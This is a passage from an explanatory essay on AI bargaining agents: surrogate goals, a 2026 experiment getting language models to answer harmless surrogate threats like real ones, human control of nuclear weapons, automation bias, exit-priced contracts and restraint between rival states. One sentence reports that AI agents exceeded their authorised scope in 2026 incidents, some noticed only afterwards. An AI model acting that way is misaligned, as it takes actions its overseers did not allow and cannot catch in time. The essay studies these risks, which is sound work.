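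Bob's surrogate goal is a one-sided version of the same idea, because he changes his agent's instructions and Alice only has to respond to them. It also protects only Bob. Alice still loses $100 when her threat fails, whereas both countries benefit from avoiding a war over the desert.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda describes another version, in which two AIs bargain as before but, if they can't agree, simulate a war and honour the result. It mentions single combat as a possible historical precedent. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies safe Pareto improvements that use promises whose breach others can detect afterwards. Such promises could make safe Pareto improvements easier to use, because it is probably easier for a government to see whether its neighbour has disarmed than to check what a commission's members think they are paid to do.

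A party that can commit might still prefer to commit to taking everything. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that this is often true, but reply that the other side may refuse to reward such commitments, out of a sense of fairness or to build a reputation for resisting coercion. The other side has less reason to resist a change that never leaves it worse off.

### Whether each side would agree

Even if everybody would gain from a safe Pareto improvement, one party might worry that agreeing to it will make the others bargain harder. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2025, first released in 2024), DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé ask when players who do have beliefs about each other's behaviour would choose to take part. The players use programs that *renegotiate*. Each program makes its usual demand, and if the demands clash, it proposes outcomes that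 are better for both sides than conflict. If the proposals match, the programs carry out one of those outcomes.

Suppose two agents each demand 60 out of 100 and get nothing if they fail to agree. An agent that fully conceded would get 40. DiGiovanni and colleagues find that, under certain assumptions, the agents would choose to renegotiate and each would get at least as much as it would by conceding, which here is 40.

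But this protection could encourage agents to demand more. An agent that demands 60 normally risks getting nothing. With the protection, it can expect at least 40 even if the other agent also demands 60. If both respond by demanding 90, each is sure of only 10, so they avoid a conflict but may waste most of what they were dividing.

An agent might therefore agree to renegotiate only if the other agent's demand doesn't depend on that agreement. The research agenda calls this *participation independence*. A stricter condition is that each agent demands what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the other wouldn't renegotiate. Suppose an agent demands 60 from everyone because it expects most others to renegotiate, but would otherwise have demanded 50. It meets the first condition but not the second. The agenda leaves open which condition is necessary.

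It also lists several assumptions behind the 2024 result that need more work:

- **Timing:** The agents commit independently of each other. If one can commit first and announce it, the incentives may change. Unpublished work at the Center suggests that the main argument survives, but the researchers still have to check this.
- **Beliefs:** An agent doesn't expect those who refuse to renegotiate to bargain harder against those who accept.
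- **Verification:** Each agent can check precisely what the other would have done in response to different commitments. Surrogate goals may avoid this requirement if it is enough to verify that an agent has the goal and full control over the decision.

The agents might also insist on different safe Pareto improvements. Suppose one version of the desert agreement lets Aliceland take the desert whenever both leaders claim it, and another favours Bobbesia. Both are better than war, but the countries can now argue over which to use. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a country could accept whichever version the other proposes, since it still gains from avoiding war. In a later summary, the Center on Long-Term Risk adds that an agent might opt out to signal that it is aggressive.

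The order in which an agent makes its commitments could also matter. An agent that adopts a surrogate goal before deciding what to demand will dislike threats against that goal, so it has a reason not to provoke them. If its owner sets the demands first, he may ask for too much because he knows the threats will be harmless to him. The Center therefore worries that AI systems or their developers could make hasty commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements later. It plans to test whether current models recommend such commitments, and reports from informal experience that the models are mostly poor at reasoning about the subject.

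### The 2026 experiment

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could act as if they had a surrogate goal. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they then selected and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants a restaurant owner to pay for a listing in its online directory. It threatens either to spend money spreading damaging rumours about him or to burn the same amount.

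The researchers asked each model 20 times whether the target should give in. If a model gave in to the ordinary threat 12 times out of 20, it should also give in to the threat to burn money about 12 times out of 20 once it had the surrogate goal. They compared four methods of achieving this:

- **A simple prompt** explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning** trained a model further on examples, so that it learned to answer threats to burn money as it had answered ordinary threats.
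- **The three-step method** asked the model whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, then had it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and finally asked it to respond to the rewritten version. Each step took place in a separate conversation.
- **The three-step method with a trained translator** used a fine-tuned model for the rewriting.

Because the conversations were separate, the model did not know in the last step that the original threat was harmless. If it had known, it might have been less willing to give in. The same temptation makes Bob's override a problem.

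To look for side effects, the researchers also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which someone could prevent money from burning but nobody was making a threat. Some were deliberately confusing, such as one in which a bush fire was "threatening" a house full of cash. The percentages below are rough estimates of how much each method changed a model's probability of acting to save the money.

| | Match with the response to ordinary threats | Change when nobody made a threat |
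|---|---|---|
| **Simple prompt, with written reasoning** | Much worse than the other methods | Slightly over 5% |
| **Simple prompt, without written reasoning** | Much worse than the other methods | Over 10% |
| **Fine-tuning** | Closest | About 9% |
| **Three-step method, with or without a trained translator** | Close second | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |

The three-step method did best overall. If the model finds no surrogate threat in the first step, it answers the original question from a prompt that doesn't mention surrogate goals. The method had little or no effect on performance in tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus much worse at some of these tests, apparently because the model refused to answer more often, but it didn't have this effect on GPT-4.

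The comparison between methods is somewhat uneven. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, using about two thirds of the scenarios for training and the rest for testing. When GPT-3.5 used the three-step method, it refused to rewrite so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable answers.

The researchers also had to adjust the models' ordinary behaviour before testing. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats. Such models already treat all threats alike, so they don't need a surrogate goal for that, though the researchers thought it unclear whether refusing every threat was reasonable. Other models gave in even to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. The final instructions made the models' responses more varied and told them to ignore pointless threats. The experiment therefore measured how well each method copied behaviour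 that the researchers had partly designed.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were all at least two years old when the paper appeared in April 2026. Newer models may follow a simple prompt much better, or be more likely to notice that a surrogate threat is harmless and refuse. The methods could therefore rank differently today.

No threatener took part in the experiment either, so it showed that a model can respond to two threats in nearly the same way, but not that an opponent would believe this and choose the harmless threat. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract from the target with each kind of threat. This measure would also help when the target has more choices than giving in or refusing. For example, Bob could answer hostile advertisements with favourable ones, but there is no obvious equivalent response to burning money.

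### When the original threat remains attractive

A surrogate goal depends on the same ability to commit that makes threats credible. A system that lets Alice verify how Bob's agent will respond may also let Bob verify that Alice's agent will run the advertisements. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* acknowledges that if AIs can read each other's decision procedures, aggressive commitments may become more credible and so more attractive. Bob's defence could then reduce the damage from each failed threat, but the technology it relies on could lead to more threats.

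To frighten Bob's agent as much as possible, Alice might also threaten both goals at once, by saying she will burn $100 and run the advertisements. Baumann proposes a surrogate goal without an upper limit, so that a threatener who wants a bigger threat can make a larger sphere or burn more money. This doesn't help against someone who wants to hurt Bob anyway, because burning money wouldn't satisfy them.

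The defence is weakest when a threat affects several people. Suppose the advertisements would also hurt a farmer who supplies Bob's restaurant. The farmer would pay Alice $40 to stop them, but nothing to stop her from burning money. Alice can put pressure on both Bob and the farmer by threatening to run the advertisements, so she may ignore Bob's surrogate goal. If she then carries out the threat, both men suffer.

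The farmer could also adopt a surrogate goal, but it would have to match Bob's closely enough for one harmless threat to put the same pressure on both. Baumann makes this point about relatives who all want to protect the same person. If they choose different surrogate goals, a threatener may still prefer to threaten that person's life, because that one threat puts pressure on the whole family. The relatives would need to coordinate their choices, but each might be tempted to choose a rarer goal in the hope of attracting fewer threats.

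## Limiting commitments and keeping humans in control

Surrogate goals reduce the harm from a failed threat but don't stop people from making threats. Governments could instead forbid the most dangerous commitments or require agents to make only commitments that someone can undo. But a party that wants others to believe its threats has a reason to evade any such limit.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

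In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser said the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). China's official summary made a similar point, according to Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to 'no AI control over nuclear weapons'*.

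The statement covers only the decision to use the weapons, not the warning systems that inform that decision or the software that might choose targets. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* cites Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who considered the statement an important point of agreement but saw signs that both countries were integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

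Xi and Biden's successor, Donald Trump, reached a broader but vaguer understanding in Shenzhen in November 2026. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes it as meaning that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, but also that no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved. Being involved is weaker than being in control, since an officer who merely passes on a machine's order is involved. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes China's state news agency, which reported Xi as saying that the countries should work together to keep AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work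 or be monitored.

Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin also issued a joint peace declaration in Shenzhen. It promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists its subjects as UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war, so human control of AI seems to have been left to the talks between Trump and Xi. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (Perry World House, 2026) observes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons, but have not formally committed to renouncing it.

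American law may go further. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review said the United States would keep a human "in the loop", and the defence authorization act for 2025 made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders. These are statements of policy, which a later government can change fairly easily. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The bill would also require autonomous weapons to include ways for people to intervene, but it encourages the military to use such weapons widely and does not ban AI from nuclear targeting.

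In mid-November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final version of the bill. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain, with Democrats about to take control of both chambers.

### Whether a rival could check, and what the promise costs

To find out whether a missile launch order has to pass through a person, inspectors would probably have to examine the command system, which no state is likely to allow. Satellite images can be used to count missile silos, but they can't show this. Even if inspectors watched an officer turn a key during an exercise, they still wouldn't know whether software could bypass him in a war.

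The two sides would also have to agree on what they were checking. According to The Straits Times, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because both countries could otherwise use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. Commercial AI may make agreement easier because, as Perry World House points out, some of the industry's standards and testing practices are already public, so an agreement could refer to them without exposing a classified programme.

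Verification matters less if the concern is a state that automates its weapons to frighten others. A government that breaks a promise of human control gains leverage only if the rival knows about it, so it has a reason to let the rival find out. A domestic ban would then weaken the threat, because the president would have to claim he had broken the law by handing the decision to a machine, and the rival might not believe him.

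But a state may have other reasons to automate, as the Soviet Union did when it built Perimeter in secret. It could also keep its promise until a crisis and then announce that it had switched the machine on. Or it could deny having such a machine while encouraging rumours. Schwartz and Horowitz suspect that a rival might consider backing down if it merely had good reason to think the machine existed.

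The bargaining power a state gives up by keeping a human in control depends on how reliable the machine would be. In the earlier game of Chicken, a driver who visibly hands the wheel to a machine wins 1 if the other driver still has a choice. A crash loses the driver 10, so if the machine causes one by mistake with probability *e*, the driver averages 1 − 11*e*. When both drivers keep the wheel, each averages −0.1, so delegating is better only if *e* is below 10%. If a crash loses the driver 1,000 instead, *e* has to be below 0.1%. A state that keeps a human in charge of nuclear weapons therefore gives up little bargaining power unless it has an extremely reliable machine.

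A leader who overestimates the machine will still want to delegate. A ban that both sides obeyed would help both, since in the earlier example the freedom to delegate doubled each driver's average loss. But with a reliable machine, each driver would do best by being the only one to break the ban. So the ban needs a further penalty, or enough doubt about the machines that neither side wants to use them.

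### When people approve what the machine recommends

A person in the loop might not exercise any control. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to point out. They also followed its wrong advice when instruments they knew to be fully reliable contradicted it.

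Expertise only partly protects people from following bad advice from an AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, they were correct 46% of the time, and inexperienced radiologists were correct 20% of the time. An officer assessing a missile warning would have less evidence than the radiologists did and perhaps a few minutes to decide, and he would probably never have seen a real attack.

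Some familiarity with AI may make over-reliance on it worse. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to relying on it, those with a little more relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short training course could therefore make operators more trusting of AI.

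People also can't stop an action they don't notice. In 2026, leading AI developers disclosed several incidents in which agents had exceeded their authorised scope. The developers discovered some of these incidents only afterwards.

A state can obey a rule requiring human control and still keep most of an automated threat's credibility by exploiting automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's recommendations. It can require approval from an officer who has strict orders, little information and two minutes to decide. Suppose he approves 95% of the machine's recommendations, whether they are right or wrong. If the machine rarely errs, a target that defies a threat of 100 units of harm still faces an expected harm of up to 95 units. The officer also approves 95% of false alarms.

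A stricter rule would have to cover what the officer knows and how much time he has. The Senate committee's bill would partly do this for autonomous weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, it would require the systems to give their operators adequate monitoring data and would create a record of failures and near misses. That record could show how often operators catch mistakes. The military could also test operators with simulated false alarms, as long as they didn't know which alarms were tests.

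### Commitments that someone can leave at a price

Outside nuclear command, parties often need to bind themselves but may have good reasons to change course. In the 1990s the computer scientists Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser proposed *levelled commitment contracts* for software agents. Either party can leave such a contract by paying an agreed penalty, without having to prove that anything went wrong. The Boomerang protocol described earlier instead allows withdrawal without penalty for a short time.

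Suppose that one agent, the carrier, agrees to deliver goods for another, the customer. If the delivery goes ahead, the carrier gains 10 and the customer gains 40. Three things can happen after they sign:

- 60% of the time, nothing changes.
- 20% of the time, somebody else offers the carrier a job that would earn it 30 instead of 10, and it can't do both.
- 20% of the time, the carrier's truck breaks down, and making the delivery anyway would leave it 90 worse off.

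If the carrier leaves the contract, the customer loses the 20 it has spent on preparations but receives the exit price.

| Exit price | When the carrier delivers | Carrier's average gain | Customer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 60% of the time | 12 | 16 |
| **30** | 80% of the time | 2 | 34 |
| **No exit** | Always, if it signs | −10 | 40 |

If exit is free, the carrier abandons the customer whenever a better job comes along. If exit is impossible, the carrier would lose money on average, so it refuses to sign and the customer gets nothing. If exit costs 30, the carrier rejects the other job, which pays 30 and would leave it with nothing after the exit price, while delivering earns it 10. But it still leaves if the truck breaks down. The customer can rely on the carrier somewhat less than under an unbreakable contract, but the carrier is willing to sign.

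Sandholm and Lesser also studied what happens when both parties want to leave. If the customer finds a cheaper carrier just as the truck breaks down, each may wait for the other to leave first and pay the penalty, and they may then go through with a contract that neither wants. Sandholm and Lesser found that levelled contracts can benefit both parties despite this strategic behaviour, and can make some deals possible that neither would accept under full commitment.

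An exit price can make a threat more flexible too. Suppose that carrying out a threat usually costs the threatener 20, but one time in a hundred it would cost 10,000 because the target has a powerful ally. With an exit price of 50, he would rather carry out the threat in the ordinary case but pay to cancel it if the ally appears. The target still expects him to follow through 99% of the time. If he has to act on the threat, he loses about 20 on average, compared with about 120 if he can't leave. He therefore has his own reason to keep an exit, so this limit survives the incentive to delegate. (It also makes extortion safer for the extortionist, which may encourage more of it.)

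An exit price doesn't work for a threat that would always cost 10,000 to carry out. Like any forfeit, the price would have to exceed that cost, so paying it would be as ruinous as carrying out the threat.

Another rule would let the two parties cancel any commitment by mutual consent. This doesn't weaken a promise, because the person who benefits from it can refuse to cancel. With a threat, the target always wants to cancel, but the threatener can demand payment for agreeing. In the earlier extortion example, the target would then pay 40 under Nash's model of bargaining. A target that expects this will refuse an initial demand for nearly 100.

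The rule therefore reduces extortion and gives the parties a way to avoid the harm. But this threatener could demand more with a commitment that nobody can cancel, so he would try to avoid the rule if he could make one. The rule's success depends on making such commitments hard to obtain.

### Identifiers, reputation and liability

Parties who know whom they are dealing with may not need binding devices. If an agent has a lasting identifier, others can look up how it behaved before. Suppose an agent earns 5 from each deal, and cheating in this one would gain it 30 but lose it twenty future deals. It would give up 100 in future earnings, so its promise not to cheat is credible. The agent can still break the promise, so its owner can correct a mistake.

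The same record can support threats. An extortionist that loses 20 by punishing one target gains overall if its reputation makes one later target pay 30. Hammond and colleagues doubt that building such a reputation is often practical, but it may be for an extortionist whose losses are small and whose real identity is unknown. Ransomware gangs already use names that victims recognise, which helps them show that they carry out their threats and return files after payment.

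An agent can build a reputation if others can recognise it again, but they can hold its owner legally liable only if they can find that owner. Linking identifiers to real people or companies, as Chan and colleagues propose, therefore does more to deter extortion than letting agents build records under invented names. The link would do little harm to an honest seller, but it would give the police evidence against an extortionist.

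The law also has to penalize the demand itself. An extortionist that is liable only for the harm it does pays nothing as long as its targets give in, and its threats may be so credible that the targets always give in. Suppose instead that demanding 30 carries a fine of 100 and that the authorities catch 40% of extortionists. The expected fine is 40, which is more than the 30 demanded, so the demand is no longer worth making. Many legal systems punish blackmail whether or not the victim pays.

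Liability also changes whether an owner wants an override. In an earlier example, a threatener gained 88 on average from a machine with a 10% error rate, although each mistake caused bystanders 5,000 in damage. If he had to compensate them, he would lose 412 on average and would do better to keep the power to stop the machine. But if he owned only 500 and bankruptcy cleared the rest of his debt, he would still gain 38 on average. The law could prevent this by requiring owners to insure their agents.

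These arrangements need courts and police that can reach the owner. They could restrain companies and many criminals, but there is no comparable authority over a nuclear-armed state.

### Whether rival states can promise restraint

If a state seems about to gain overwhelming power from AI, a frightened rival might attack before that happens. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers how the state could reassure its rival. It could send *costly signals*, which convey information or change the state's incentives by imposing costs, or offer the foreclosure guarantees mentioned earlier, which remove its option of overwhelming the rival.

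A public pledge is a costly signal if breaking it would damage the state's reputation. But a penalty that is large enough today may be too small later. Suppose a state would lose 50 by breaking its pledge. It would keep its word if it could gain 30 by attacking, but not if AI raised that gain to 500. An aggressive government could also pretend to be restrained until the gain was large enough. *Demonstrating Restraint* calls this the *power shift* problem. It also describes a *type shift* problem, in which a government sincerely promises restraint, but later its aims change as its power grows or a successor has different aims.

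Removing the option deals with both problems if the removal lasts. A new president can't launch an attack the country has no means of making. But some proposals are easier to reverse than they look. *Demonstrating Restraint* discusses writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that guide AI models' behaviour. A government that controlled the developers could rewrite those specifications, so a rival would need assurance about future versions too. Hardware that prevents AI systems from acquiring certain capabilities might last longer, but the state would also have to give up any legitimate use of those capabilities.

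The promise may work even if the rival doesn't fully believe it. Suppose the rival sees a 50% chance that AI can give a country decisive power, a 50% chance that the United States will get there first, and a 40% chance that the United States would then use this power to destroy it. The overall chance of destruction is 10%. If the rival would lose 1,000 by being destroyed and 80 by attacking first, it attacks, because waiting carries an expected loss of 100. If the promise lowers the last probability from 40% to 20%, the expected loss from waiting falls to 50 and the rival waits, even though it still sees a one in five chance that the United States would break the promise.

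RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models two states that could agree to slow their race toward artificial general intelligence (AGI). Each state first decides how much to oversee its own AI industry beyond what it needs for domestic reasons. Then, in each period until AGI arrives, it can comply, race openly or cheat in secret. A state that doesn't know what its own companies are doing can't prove to a rival that it is complying.

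In the model, fear of a shared catastrophe deters some cheating, but deterring a state from cheating to get ahead also requires that it expect to be caught. The threat of punishment weakens as AGI approaches because less time remains for sanctions. Suppose secret cheating gains a state 20, its rival detects it half the time, and the rival then imposes sanctions that reduce the state's payoff by 5 a year until AGI arrives. The expected loss is 25 with ten years left, which is enough to deter cheating, but only 10 with four years left.

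RAND suggests preparing penalties and rewards that would still apply after AGI arrives. In the example, each state could put down a deposit of 30 that it loses if its rival catches it cheating. This would add 15 to the expected punishment, which would again exceed the gain from cheating. The states would have to set this up early, while they can still punish each other for refusing. They would also need someone to hold the deposits whom neither state could overpower, even with AGI.

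Restraint can fail in the model even when both states want it, because each doubts that the other will open its industry to inspection. The state that finds openness harder determines whether an agreement is possible. RAND therefore suggests that a state consider helping its rival build the means of oversight, for example through technical assistance or shared monitoring. It also recommends investing in trusted hardware and other methods that would let a state prove compliance without revealing secrets.
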